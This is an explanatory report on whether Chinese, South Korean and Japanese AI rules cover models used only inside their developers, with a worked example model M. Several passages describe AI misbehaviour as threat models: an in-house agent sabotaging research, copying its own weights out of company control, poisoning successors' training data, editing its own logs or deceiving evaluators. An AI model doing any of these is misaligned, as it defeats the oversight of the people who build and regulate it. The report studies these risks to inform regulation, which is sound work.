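# How Chinese, South Korean and Japanese AI rules treat models kept for internal research

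## Internal research models and what brings a law into play

An internal research model is an AI model used only inside the organisation that built it, either before release or with no release planned. Companies that build large AI models usually use them in-house first, where engineers run them on their own code and experiments for weeks or months, and some models never go on sale. China, South Korea and Japan have each adopted rules on AI since 2023. Whether those rules cover an internal research model depends first on what triggers them. A law that starts to apply when a company opens a service to customers does not cover a model that is still used only in-house.

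In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) found little public evidence of in-house use. Their examples include GPT-4, which OpenAI had available internally for six months before releasing it, and TestGen-LLM, a code-generating tool that Meta ran only on its own Instagram and Facebook platforms. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, by Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues, describes a later case in which Anthropic's staff could use Mythos Preview, a model with advanced cyberattack abilities, for at least six weeks before the company announced it. All three developers are American.

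Part of the delay comes from testing, as developers evaluate a new model, fix the problems they find and evaluate it again. Other reasons are commercial. Stix and colleagues argue that a model able to do the work of AI researchers, a developer's scarcest staff, could be worth more doing that work than earning licence fees, and that a company in a close race has reason to keep its best model from rivals. They point to Safe Superintelligence, which says its only product will be an AI far beyond human ability; any models it trains along the way would presumably stay internal. This is more a forecast based on incentives than a record of what companies do. Some models are also unfit for sale by design. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) explains that developers keep "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request, because an unrestricted model is more useful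 in research.

*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) counts a model as internal if it does AI research, generates training data, evaluates other models or maintains the developer's core infrastructure, even when customers can use the same model. That definition covers more of the work that matters for safety. A narrower definition that excludes models already on sale is more useful for questions of legal scope, because putting a model on sale usually brings the law into play.

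Automated AI research means AI systems doing part of the work of building AI, such as writing training code, designing experiments or improving other models. It draws regulatory attention because a model used this way can do damage even if no customer uses it. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, argues in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) that a test just before release would come too late, because an agent with access to a developer's systems could already have sabotaged further research or copied its own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) out of the company's control. Charnock and colleagues list another risk, that a faulty or compromised model could poison the training data of its successors. Successful automated research also speeds up later development, so a developer's internal choices determine what the public gets and when.

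Outsiders learn little about models kept for internal research because, unlike products on sale, these models don't generate user complaints, independent tests or press coverage unless the company chooses to talk about them. Kwon and Casper contrast this with other American industries, where nuclear inspectors work on site and drug companies submit trial protocols before testing begins. They attribute the gap to product regulation, which imposes duties when something enters the market. Their study and a review of more than 20 legal texts by Stix and colleagues cover EU and American law, but not the law of China, South Korea or Japan.

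The same example applies to all three countries. A company runs a public chatbot. It then trains a stronger model, M, and for six months uses M only for its own experiments. M writes training code, starts test runs and reads the results. Nobody outside the company has access to M, and the chatbot runs on the older model throughout.

### Four kinds of trigger

A trigger is the fact that must be present before a law's duties apply. Four kinds matter for M.

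- Offering a service to the public: the Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) apply when someone uses generative AI to serve the public in mainland China. This is a public-service trigger, a term that has nothing to do with government services.
- Providing a model to anyone: under SB 53, California's 2025 law on the most advanced models, a developer "deploys" a model by making it available to a third party, which could be a single business customer.
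- Carrying out development at all: Japan's AI Promotion Act counts companies that merely plan to develop AI among the businesses it addresses, according to FPF's *Understanding Japan’s AI Promotion Act*, an analysis from the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank.
- Passing a training-compute threshold: South Korea's AI Basic Act reserves one set of safety duties for models above a set amount of cumulative training computation, as The Korea Herald's *Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* reported.

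The result for M depends on the trigger. The company has served the public since the chatbot opened, but M is not part of that service and no outsider receives it, so for six months M meets neither a public-service trigger nor one that depends on providing the model. M meets a development trigger by the first day of training, and possibly at the planning stage. If the total compute passes a compute threshold, M meets that trigger at that point in the training run, regardless of who uses the model afterwards.

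Compute therefore looks like the trigger best suited to in-house models, but a compute threshold can miss capable ones. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations), and lawmakers use it as a proxy for how capable and dangerous the model is likely to be. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, test this approach on SB 1047, a vetoed 2024 California bill that set its threshold at 10^26 FLOP. OpenAI's o1-mini, released in September 2024, outperformed many leading models in mathematics and coding but almost certainly fell below that threshold. Part of the strength of such models comes from the computation they use for each answer, which training compute excludes.

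The compute count is itself open to dispute. A developer may use one model to generate training data for another, or restart a failed run from a saved checkpoint, and a statute has to settle whether those operations count toward the total. Ball and Ramakrishnan's hardest case could apply to M. If M is over the threshold and discovers a more efficient design, the company could use that design to train a successor that stays under it. They do not say whether the successor would be covered because a covered model invented its architecture, only that a law with a compute trigger would have to settle the question. As M gets better at finding efficient designs, a regulator can learn less from a compute threshold about the models that follow.

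A legislature can also name internal use directly. SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both require large developers to review their risk assessments when they decide to use a model "extensively" in-house. Kwon and Casper observe that neither statute defines the word. It could refer to hours of use, the number of staff or how far the company relies on the output. M may also move gradually from trial runs to daily reliance, so a lawyer could defend either week one or month five as the start of extensive use.

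### Carve-outs, soft law and two readings of a duty

A carve-out is a clause that exempts research, development or in-house use from a law. The EU's AI Act has one for systems that a developer builds and puts into service for the sole purpose of scientific research and development. Kwon and Casper think that a model which speeds up commercial development should not qualify. A company relying on that clause would have to argue about what its model is for. But if a law applies only to public services, a company that does not use the model to provide one has no duty under that law, whatever the model's purpose.

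One article of China's 2023 measures contains both a public-service trigger and an exemption for organisations that develop and use generative AI without offering it to the public. Other laws have only one of the two, and whether they exempt research does not settle whether they cover M. A law without a research exemption may still not apply to M because its trigger is narrow. M may also be covered despite a generous exemption for academic science if it is used to develop next year's product.

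An instrument can also cover M without binding anyone. Binding law creates duties that an authority can enforce. Soft law is official guidance that sets expectations but carries no penalty. Japan relied on soft law for years, issuing guidelines in 2022 and 2024. A document's label does not always show which kind it is. Japan's AI Promotion Act is a statute, but FPF finds that it places only one direct obligation on companies, to "endeavor to cooperate" with government measures, and sets no penalty for failing to do so.

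The last distinction arises because M's developer also runs a chatbot, which already makes it a regulated company. Suppose a law requires such companies to assess the risks of their AI. On the company-based reading, the duty covers everything a regulated company builds, including M. On the model-based reading, it covers only the models the company offers to others, so it doesn't apply to M until release. Legal texts often allow both readings. For instance, Article 7 of China's measures requires providers of generative AI services to train on data from lawful sources, but it doesn't specify whether this applies to every model they train or only the ones behind the public service.

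The company-based reading fits the way risk arises, since M and the chatbot may share code, data and staff, and a company should not be able to escape a duty by keeping its strongest model in-house. But it would treat competitors oddly. If two companies ran identical in-house research, only the one that also sold a chatbot would owe any duty for it. The model-based reading avoids that difference but leaves both companies' in-house research unsupervised.

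Ball and Ramakrishnan make a related argument about new laws. They propose that a statute apply to large developers themselves, identified for example by annual spending on AI research, and cover the company's activities as a whole, including protection against sabotage by insiders. Their proposal is meant to help American legislatures decide what should trigger a new law, so it does not settle how a court should read an existing duty. Their reasons still lend some support to the company-based reading, because they too see risk in what a developer does and not only in what it ships.

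### Four questions and the main instruments

The four questions for any law or guideline are whether it covers M, from what moment, what the company must do, and what happens if the company does not do it.

The second question matters more than it may seem to, because a duty that begins at release begins only after six months of use. The answer to the fourth can cancel out favourable answers to the other three. Kwon and Casper describe an American federal bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, that would require developers to hand over code and model weights on request, including for models they keep in-house. But its prohibition applies only to release, so the bill provides no way to enforce that requirement for a model that is never released. Officials would also need to know that the model exists before they could ask for it.

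The Korean rules are still changing. Between 22 June and 3 August 2026, members of the National Assembly introduced nine bills to amend the AI Basic Act, and one of them would let the state designate high-risk models (안, 2026, *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건*). On 6 November, Korea's national AI strategy committee decided to revise that Act and other existing laws before writing new ones (김, 2026, *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선…국가AI전략위 3차 전체회의서 확정*).

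The main instruments, by date:

- 10 July 2023: China issues its interim measures on generative AI services, in force from 15 August 2023.
- 2024: Japan publishes its AI Business Operator Guidelines, which are soft law.
- 21 January 2025: South Korea enacts the AI Basic Act, which CSET's *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), an English translation, calls a framework act. It took effect on 22 January 2026.
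- 28 May 2025: Japan's parliament approves the AI Promotion Act. Most of its provisions took effect on 4 June 2025.
- September 2025: China publishes version 2.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework, also soft law.
- 20 January 2026: South Korea promulgates amendments to the AI Basic Act. Some applied from 22 January, and Shin & Kim's *AI 산업 육성 강화를 위한 AI기본법 시행령 개정안 입법예고* (2026), a law firm's briefing, gives 21 July 2026 as the starting date for the rest.
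- August 2026: South Korea's science ministry has a draft notice out for comment on how companies are to carry out the safety duty for models trained with 10^26 FLOP or more. BSA's *「인공지능 안전성 확보 의무 이행방법에 관한 고시」 제정안에 관한 의견서* (2026), a software-industry lobby's response dated 24 August, asks the ministry to postpone it.

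## China's generative AI measures and services offered to the public

China's central government issued the 24-article Interim Measures in 2023. Whether they apply to an internal research model depends almost entirely on Article 2. It covers services offered to the public in mainland China that generate text, images, audio, video or other content. It exempts industry associations, enterprises, education and research institutions, public cultural bodies and similar organisations, as long as they have not offered such a service to the mainland public.

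That list includes enterprises as well as universities, so the research exemption covers commercial work. It sets no limit on a model's size, training compute or abilities, or on how long a company may keep using the model in-house.

Article 22 defines generative AI technology as models and related technologies that can generate content, which includes M, since code is a kind of text. It defines a provider as an organisation or individual that uses this technology to provide generative AI services, including through a programming interface. Article 2 limits "generative AI services" to services for the mainland public, so building a model does not make a company a provider unless it also offers such a service. Most of the duties in the measures fall on providers.

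### What the April 2023 draft covered

The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, published a draft of the measures on 11 April 2023 and took comments until 10 May. The law firm Han Kun compared the draft with the final version in *《生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法》与征求意见稿对比* (2023). Article 2 of the draft covered those who research, develop or use generative AI products to serve the mainland public. The final version drops research and development from that sentence and adds the exemption. It also drops code from the list of generative AI outputs, though "other content" is wide enough to include it.

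The deletion may have changed less than it seems to, because the draft also mentioned a service to the public and so could have excluded a model that never left the company. Developers building a model for a future public product had the most to gain from the change, because on a strict reading of the draft they would have owed duties from the first training run.

Officials have said little about why they dropped development from the scope clause. The CAC's question-and-answer text, *《生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法》答记者问* (2023), repeats the clause almost word for word and adds that the measures govern generative AI services, but gives no reason for the change. The available explanations come from lawyers and academics. Sun and Zeng, in *China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, say that feedback from Baidu, Xiaomi, SenseTime and other AI companies, and from research institutes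 affiliated with government bodies, appears to have played a role in the revisions. Duan, Cai and Jin, in *Interim Measures of Generative AI Services Released* (2023), say that the exclusion greatly reduces compliance work while a model is in development and reassures companies that want AI tools for their own staff. The law firm Slaughter and May, in *Full steam ahead* (2023), describes the exemption as a carve-out in favour of innovation.

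PwC's *China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) suggests instead that the drafters may have listed the exempt bodies so specifically to leave room for separate legislation on them. If so, the exemption would be more a postponement of rules for in-house research than a decision to leave it alone.

Other changes also favoured developers. The draft required providers to "ensure" that training data were true, accurate, objective and diverse, while the final text calls for effective measures to improve these qualities. The drafters removed fines of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan and a three-month limit for retraining a model that had produced illegal content. Six other government bodies, including the ministries for science and industry, joined the CAC in issuing the final version. Sun and Zeng see the CAC as less prominent in this version, with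 other agencies in charge of promoting AI.

### Who counts as the public

The measures never define "the public", but use by a company's own staff is exempt, because the exemption in Article 2 covers use as well as research and development and names enterprises among the organisations it applies to. Sun and Zeng add that the CAC published an expert opinion on its public WeChat account which, though not law, supported internal use and the supply of generative AI between organisations of the exempt kinds.

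Article 22 names programming interfaces, so a developer can't escape the measures by selling access to M through an interface instead of a website. But access through an interface doesn't by itself mean that a service is offered to the public, since M's own engineers presumably use one too and nobody would describe them as the public.

The wording of Article 2 also excludes services offered only to foreign users, since it refers to the public in mainland China, which does not include Hong Kong, Macao or Taiwan. But Sun and Zeng read the article as covering any service that the mainland public can access, wherever the provider is. OpenAI did not accept registrations from China, yet traders sold ChatGPT logins on the shopping site Taobao soon after ChatGPT launched. The measures do not specify how much a developer must do to keep mainland users out for its service to count as foreign.

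The measures do not specify whether they cover services for business customers, invited trials or open weights, so lawyers have had to infer the answer. In the month the measures took effect, 解 and 赵 (2023), two lawyers at Han Kun, argued in *生成式人工智能服务算法备案和安全评估要求初步分析* that selling to businesses does not by itself put a developer outside the measures. If the customer builds the model into a product for the public, such as a customer-service line that anyone can call, the authorities are quite likely to treat the developer as serving the public. A company that builds someone else's model into its own product may also be a provider.

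PwC reads the final text more narrowly. It says the draft covered anyone who serves the public directly or indirectly, while the measures cover only those who do so directly. Suppose M's developer licenses M to a bank, and the bank opens a chatbot to the public. On PwC's reading only the bank is a provider, while on Han Kun's both may be. Article 22's mention of programming interfaces supports Han Kun's reading, because many of the customers who pay for interface access are businesses building products for other people. If the bank gives M only to its own analysts, the two readings agree. PwC holds that supply to anyone other than the public is out of scope, regardless of the supplier, which fits the opinion on the CAC's WeChat account. M's developer could therefore license M to another company for internal use without triggering the measures.

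Whether an invited trial counts as a service to the public depends on its scale. 解 and 赵 warn that an internal test or a limited beta is not automatically exempt, especially once the number of testers has grown, but neither they nor the measures set a threshold. They also describe a 2017 draft from the industry ministry, not formally in effect when they wrote, that would have counted pilots and commercial trials as public launches for the purpose of security assessments. The draft at least suggests that officials would give little weight to the label "trial". Ten thousand people who signed up on a web page look like the public, unlike ten partner laboratories under contract, and a developer whose trial falls between these cases has to guess whether the measures apply.

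Open weights are the least certain case. Suppose the company publishes M's weights but runs no service itself. On a literal reading of the definitions, the company has distributed technology, and the provider is whoever downloads the weights and uses them to run a public service. Article 7 would then require that provider to use a foundation model from a lawful source. This is an inference from the definitions, because the measures do not mention open weights.

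China's 2022 provisions on "deep synthesis" (AI-generated text, images, voices and similar content) could still apply to the publisher, because they cover technical supporters as well as service providers. 解 and 赵 explain that both must file their algorithms if the service can influence public opinion. Those who supply models or templates that can generate or edit faces or voices must also carry out a security assessment. A published image model could fit that description more easily than a model that only writes training code.

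### When the developer also runs a chatbot

M's developer offers services to the public, but none of them use M. Whether the developer keeps the exemption for M depends on whether the exemption applies to a company as a whole or to each model.

The company-based reading starts from Article 2, which lists organisations. A company that offers the public a generative AI service, such as a chatbot, no longer looks like the kind of organisation the article describes. Article 7 also supports this reading because it does not limit its duties to the models behind the service. So does Article 8, which covers data labelling during the development of generative AI "technology", a different word from the one the measures use for services. Slaughter and May also summarise the exemption as one for organisations.

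Duan and colleagues, by contrast, describe the measures as excluding the research, development and application of technologies that do not serve the domestic public. Under that wording, M qualifies for the exemption regardless of what else its developer sells. The official Chinese text allows this reading. The exemption ends in the particle 的, which can turn the whole clause into a condition, so it can mean "where an enterprise develops AI and does not offer it to the public" as easily as "an enterprise that does not offer AI to the public". Neither law firm was writing about a company that offers some AI to the public and keeps other models internal, so neither summary is strong evidence of how the exemption applies to one.

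A better argument for the model-based reading is that a developer can lose an exemption without coming within a law's scope. Article 2 first applies the measures to the use of generative AI to provide services to the public, and the company doesn't use M for that. PwC criticizes the drafting on the same logic, arguing that the general scope clause already excludes supply to people other than the public, so a list of exempt bodies adds little and looks imprecise. If that is right, the exemption only spells out what the scope clause implies, and M's developer does not need it. The model-based reading is the stronger of the two, though the wording of Articles 7 and 8 leaves the other possible.

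The choice of reading has a limited effect on M's developer. If the CAC adopted the company-based reading, the developer would have to use lawful training data under Article 7 and follow the data-labelling rules in Article 8. Article 4 would also require it to take measures against discrimination when designing algorithms and choosing data. The company would not have to file M's algorithm, because the filing duty concerns services. Nor would it have to test M for dangerous abilities, limit M's access to company systems or tell anyone that M exists.

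The penalties also fit in-house models badly. Article 21 refers to other laws, such as those on cybersecurity and personal data. Where those laws have no applicable provision, the authorities can issue a warning, circulate criticism or order a correction, and they can suspend the related service if the company refuses or the case is serious. M has no service to suspend, so an official who objected to its training data would need a penalty in one of those other laws, or a way to treat the chatbot as the related service.

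### What a release requires of earlier work

Once the company uses M to run its chatbot, the measures cover M on either reading, and several duties concern work that is already finished. Besides lawful data, Article 7 requires a lawfully sourced foundation model, respect for intellectual property, consent or another legal ground for using personal information, and effective steps to improve data quality. If people label data by hand during development, Article 8 requires the provider to write clear labelling rules, assess label quality, check samples for accuracy and train the labellers.

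The measures do not specify whether these duties cover training that ended before the company offered the model to anyone. A developer that hopes to release M one day would be unwise to assume that they don't. Consent is hard to collect after the fact, and a company that never recorded where its data came from can't reconstruct the record a year later. Unless it is certain that it will never release M, a cautious developer therefore has reason to train M with these duties in mind from the start, even though they don't apply while M stays in-house.

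Article 17 adds a security assessment and an algorithm filing for services "with public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization". 解 and 赵 note that none of the three main regulations defines the phrase, so they borrow from a 2018 rule on internet services, which lists forums, chat rooms, short video, live streaming and other channels through which the public can express views or organise. They say a service may qualify if its audience is open and unspecified, or if users can comment and post. A general chatbot would almost certainly qualify.

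The filing rules, which date from 2022, require a provider to submit its name, the form of the service, the field of use, the type of algorithm, a self-assessment report and the text for public display within ten working days of starting the service. The authorities then have 30 working days, but 解 and 赵 put the usual wait in 2023 at two to three months, because officials often ask for more material. The rules therefore allow a provider to file after launch, but in practice the process looked more like licensing. Sun and Zeng cite a report that by 4 September 2023 eleven companies had completed their filings and "received approval" to serve the public. Distributors were also cautious. On 31 July 2023, before the measures were in force, a leading app store announced the removal of nearly 100 apps offering ChatGPT-related services, citing the deep synthesis rules.

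The CAC's security assessment covers staffing, internal rules, data security, user accounts and content review. The police and the industry ministry also run their own assessments, and 解 and 赵 could not say in 2023 whether the government would merge them all. Because these assessments concern a service that is about to open or already running, the authorities do not learn from them what M did during its six months in-house.

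Inspections come closer to that. Article 19 requires providers to cooperate when officials inspect a generative AI service, to explain the sources and types of training data, the labelling rules and how the algorithm works, and to provide technical and data support. The draft would have let inspectors ask for descriptions. Sun and Zeng think the final version is stricter and entitles inspectors to the training data and algorithms themselves. That is a bold reading of a duty to "explain" and assist. Even on a narrower reading, if M generated some of the chatbot's training data, the provider would have to mention M to explain the sources honestly. The inspector would then learn of M only as a source of data, and the article gives no separate power to examine it.

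### The figures in GB/T 45654-2025

The measures give no numbers. Those are in a national standard, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), also known as GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect on 1 November 2025. GB/T standards are recommended rather than mandatory, but this one supports filing, testing and evaluation, so a company that wants its filing accepted has reason to meet it. Baidu, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek helped draft it. Like the measures, it defines a generative AI service as one for the public, so both apply when a service is offered to the public.

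| What the assessor checks | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Each source of training data, before and after collection | 10% of the developer's assessment records | No more than 5% illegal or unhealthy content |
| Training data, checked by people | 4,000 items for each type, such as text or images | At least 96% acceptable |
| Training data, checked by software | 10% of the data of each type | At least 98% acceptable |
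| The model's answers to risky questions | 1,000 questions from a bank of at least 2,000 | At least 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 from a bank of at least 500 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 from a bank of at least 500 | No more than 5% refused |

Only the 5% limit on data sources and the 90% pass mark for answers are among the standard's main requirements. The sample sizes and the other pass marks come from an appendix headed "for reference". A developer may collect from a source in which 4 or 5% of the material is illegal or unhealthy, but must then filter all the data before training. A manual check should find that no more than 4% of what remains is illegal or unhealthy.

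The assessor works largely from records. For data sources, these are the assessments the developer made before collecting the data. A developer that trained M without planning to release it may not have made any, and so could fail on this point even if its data were clean.

The standard lists 31 kinds of risk for these tests, covering content that violates socialist values, discrimination, commercial misconduct, infringement of other people's rights, and unreliable answers in sensitive fields such as medicine. A model that copied its own weights or sabotaged an experiment could pass all of these tests. A separate, non-binding document, the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, covers loss of control.

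But the standard does affect automated AI research when M helps build the next public model. It counts data that a company produces itself as self-collected data, for which the provider must keep collection records, and it requires the provider to filter all training data. Both rules would apply to M's synthetic text once the company trains the chatbot on it.

The rules on labelling are even stricter. Article 8 of the measures mentions only manual labelling, whereas the standard defines annotation as manual or automatic. For labels meant to make a model safer, the standard requires a reviewer to approve every item, and its appendix describes this as a full manual review. A company could let M write all the safety labels for the chatbot, but people would still have to check each one, which would take away much of the saving.

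Two further requirements touch on the risk of sabotage. Providers must regularly audit the code and development framework they use, and regularly inspect the model for backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a particular input triggers. If M wrote the chatbot's training code, the audit would cover M's work. But the audit concentrates on weaknesses in open-source software, and both checks protect the public model. State Administration for Market Regulation rules on separating the training environment from the one where the model answers users have a similar aim, which is to prevent data leaks and improper access. None of these provisions addresses what M might do with its access.

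### Whether later rules keep the same trigger

The labelling rules of March 2025, *人工智能生成合成内容标识办法*, require marks on AI-generated content and have no "public" wording of their own. They apply to online information service providers covered by any of three earlier regulations: the 2023 measures, the deep synthesis provisions or the provisions on recommendation algorithms. This makes their scope wider than that of the 2023 measures alone. Sun and Zeng read the deep synthesis and recommendation provisions as covering any service that uses generative AI, whether its users are individuals, companies or the public. *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (解, 任 and 周, 2026) describes the recommendation provisions as covering those who push online information to users in China.

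So a developer that sold M's image generation to a single business might have to label the images even if it offered no public service. A developer that kept M in-house would still not have to, because the labeling duty applies only when there is a service.

China's rules on human-like AI are narrower than its 2023 generative AI measures. Five departments issued the rules on 10 April 2026, and they took effect on 15 July, according to Science and Technology Daily's *New Rules to Regulate Human-like AI Interactive Services* (2026). The law firm City-Yuwa provides the full text in Japanese translation in *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026). Article 2 still requires that a service be offered to the public, and adds that it must imitate a human personality and offer continuing emotional interaction. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services*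 (2026) also contrasts these targeted rules with the broader 2023 measures.

The article excludes work assistants and scientific research services that involve no such interaction. This exclusion depends on what a service offers its users and has no bearing on in-house development, though it can look like a research exemption. M is out of scope because it is not offered to the public and forms no emotional bond with anyone.

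Once a companion service exists, its provider has duties that cover more of the development process than the 2023 measures do. Article 11 applies to pre-training and fine-tuning, and a provider that trains a model on synthetic data must assess whether the data are safe. This affects a company that uses an internal model to write training conversations for its companion app. Under Article 22 of the same rules, the provider must assess the service when it launches, when new technology changes it significantly, and when it reaches one million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. The provider must send the report to the provincial internet authority, and officials can then inspect on site.

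Fines also return. Where no other law sets a penalty, a provider that refuses to correct a violation, or commits a serious one, faces a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan, or up to 200,000 yuan if the violation has harmed someone's life or health. All of these duties still fall on providers of public services.

段, 王 and colleagues (2026) report in *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界* that the CAC has put draft rules on digital humans out for comment. They discuss these alongside new measures on ethics review, which can apply before any public service exists. A general AI statute could drop the public-service trigger. Sun and Zeng noted in 2023 that the model law proposed by the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, a state research institute, does not appear to be limited to services for the public.

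## Chinese rules that can apply before any public service exists

The exemption in China's generative AI measures exempts M only from those measures. Some other Chinese rules can apply to a company that has never launched a public service. Ethics review is the most directly relevant to M because it begins at the research stage. The Cybersecurity Law and the rules on reporting cybersecurity incidents apply to anyone who runs a computer network, including every AI developer.

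### Who must hold an ethics review

The legal basis for ethics review is the Science and Technology Progress Law, in the version that took effect on 1 January 2022. Article 103, as translated in China Daily's *Law of the People’s Republic of China on Scientific and Technological Progress* (2021), requires enterprises, universities and research institutes to set up an ethics review mechanism and review their research. Article 107 bans research and development that endangers national security, the public interest or human health, or that violates scientific ethics. Both articles apply whether or not anyone outside the organisation uses the result.

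Two sets of measures contain the detailed rules for ethics reviews. The science ministry and nine other bodies issued the general measures in September 2023, and they took effect on 1 December that year. They cover all fields of science and technology, including gene editing and AI. CSET's *(Trial) Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Reviews* (2025) is an English translation. The industry ministry published draft AI-specific measures for comment on 7 August 2025 and issued the final text with nine other departments on 20 March 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Industry and Information Technology adopted trial measures for ethical review*. The AI-specific measures took effect the same day, but the ministry did not announce them until 3 April.

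Companies already have to follow China's new AI ethics measures, although Xinhua's *China issues guideline for AI ethics governance* (2026) calls them a trial guideline. The Chinese text, reprinted by the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Physics, is phrased as obligations and provides for penalties under other laws. "Trial" means that the ministries expect to revise the measures.

Article 2 of the AI measures covers AI research and technology development in China that may raise ethical risks for human dignity, public order, life and health, the environment or sustainable development. The Chinese list ends in 等 ("and so on"), so other risks can count. The article does not require a public service, and the measures have no research exemption and no minimum size or compute threshold.

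M can therefore be covered from the planning stage, but the company itself first decides whether it is. Under the 2023 measures, an organisation assesses the ethical risks of its own research, and the project leader applies for a review if the assessment finds that the work is in scope. A developer that thinks of M as a coding tool could decide that it raises none of the listed risks. Loss of control is not on the list. It could well affect public order or life and health, but the duty to apply for a review would arise only if the developer considered those effects in its assessment.

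It is unclear whether every AI company needs an ethics committee. Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support*, which includes an unofficial translation of the AI measures, says that all companies engaged in AI development must establish one. But Article 9 of the measures refers back to Article 4 of the 2023 measures, which requires an organisation working on AI to have a committee if its research involves "sensitive" areas of ethics. Neither text defines those areas. A company training a large general-purpose model would struggle to argue that none of its work is sensitive, while a small firm adapting a model to read invoices might succeed. If a company has no committee, the project leader must still apply for review to an outside service centre that the company has engaged.

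A committee has at least seven members, who must include specialists in AI, ethics and law, and people from other organisations. Five must attend a meeting, and two-thirds of those present must approve the project. The company provides the staff, offices and money, and must ensure that the committee can work independently.

### What a committee would examine in M

The project leader submits a research plan that describes the algorithms, data sources, test methods, intended products and expected users. The application also needs a risk assessment, a plan for monitoring and emergencies, and a signed promise to follow the ethical rules. The committee normally decides within 30 days. Doing research without a required approval violates the 2023 measures, so for M the review should come before training.

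Under Article 15 of the AI measures, reviewers should concentrate on human well-being, fairness, controllability, transparency, traceability and privacy. Controllability and traceability are most directly relevant to automated AI research. Reviewers must consider whether the model stays reliable in open environments and extreme conditions, whether users can direct it and intervene in its operation, and whether the developer has plans for continuous monitoring and sudden events. They also check whether logs record enough about the data, algorithms and models to trace what happened at each stage.

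M's users are the company's own engineers. A committee could ask who can stop an experiment that M started overnight, or whether M can edit the logs of its own work. Both questions concern the dangers of a capable model, and nobody has a reason under the generative AI measures to ask them before release. But the article only lists subjects for discussion. It does not require a test of whether M can copy its weights, write malicious code or deceive its evaluators, and it sets no result that would oblige the committee to refuse. Two committees could reach opposite decisions on the same evidence about M and both comply with the article.

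Privacy is the one criterion backed by detailed statutes. The 2023 measures require the committee to check that data collection and use comply with the national rules on data security and personal information. Those rules apply to training because a developer handles the data whether or not it releases the model. They protect the people described in the data and do not address what the model can do.

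The review timetable suits a conventional research project better than one in which an AI system designs the experiments. Follow-up reviews normally take place at least once every 12 months, so M's entire six months in-house could fall between the first approval and the first follow-up. In the meantime, the project leader must report changes in ethical risk, and the committee can suspend or end the work. A developer that at first let M suggest code and later let it launch training runs unattended should report that change. But the developer would have to recognise it as a change in ethical risk, and if M's permissions expand gradually, there may never be an obvious time to report.

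The 2023 measures also make it a violation to go beyond the scope of the approved plan. Almost anything M does would fit a plan that says only that M will "assist model development". But if the plan lists the experiments, M could propose something outside it within hours, and a new decision might take a month. Two committee members can decide more quickly on minor changes that do not worsen the balance of risk and benefit. Developers will therefore have good reason to write broad plans and treat later changes as minor.

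Geopolitechs compares the system to the regulation of drugs and medical research and calls it a quasi-administrative approval process. That description fits projects that need outside experts, but it makes the process for other projects sound more official than it is, because M's developer normally appoints and funds the body that approves M.

### Which research goes to outside experts

Some projects need a second review by a panel that a provincial authority or central ministry organises. The industry ministry's *加强人工智能科技伦理治理 保障产业高质量发展* (2026), its official explanation of the AI measures, gives three categories:

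- systems that merge humans and machines and strongly affect behaviour, emotions, life or health;
- models, applications and systems able to mobilise public opinion or steer social attitudes;
- highly autonomous decision-making systems for settings that involve safety, personal health or similar risks.

All three were already on the list attached to the 2023 measures, so the AI-specific text added no new kind of AI research to that list. The text does not mention models that improve themselves or help train their successors, or any level of training compute.

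M's autonomy fits the third category, but the system must also be meant for a setting with safety or health risks, such as driving or surgery. A developer could argue that M falls outside the category because it works on a computing cluster, where the worst outcome is a wasted training run. But the word 安全 means both "safety" and "security", and an agent with access to a developer's code and model weights operates in a setting with security risks. On that reading, M belongs on the list. The narrower reading is more natural because 安全 is paired with personal health, but the wording doesn't exclude the wider one.

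M might fit the second category more easily, because that category covers developing a model with a certain ability, whether or not anyone offers the model to the public. If M is a general language model, it can presumably write persuasive political text as well as training code. Officials could then send it to outside experts because of its possible effect on public opinion, even though it has no audience. The summary accompanying CSET's translation of the 2025 draft, *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services*, similarly describes the purpose of review as confirming that a technology does not endanger lives or undermine the social order led by the Communist Party. There would be a better case for leaving a model that only writes code off the list than a general one, however much damage it could do inside the company.

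If M needs a second review, the panel must have at least five experts in the field, along with specialists in ethics and law, and nobody from the company's committee may take part. The panel examines whether the committee's opinion is lawful and reasonable, and can question the researchers. It has 30 days to respond. Follow-up reviews take place at least every six months.

Article 26 of the AI measures lets a project skip the panel if the rules on deep synthesis, recommendation algorithms or generative AI services already require registration, filing or approval, and the authorities check ethical compliance as part of that process. The ministry says the aim is to reduce the burden on companies. M is not part of any public service and has no such filing, so it would not qualify. An in-house model on the list could therefore need an expert panel when a similar model behind a filed chatbot does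 not, a rare case in which Chinese rules could be stricter before release than after it.

Listing also affects how much the government learns about a project. A company must register its ethics committee on a national platform and submit an annual report on the committee's work. It must register an individual project, including the project's plan and the results of both reviews, only if the project is on the list. If M's project is not listed, the annual report might not mention M, because the measures do not require a separate entry for each model.

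The industry and science ministries can change the list without a new statute. They could add models that carry out AI research unsupervised, and every developer of such a model would then have to register it and undergo review by outside experts. This small change to the text would give officials their first routine source of information about models like M.

### What happens if a company skips the review

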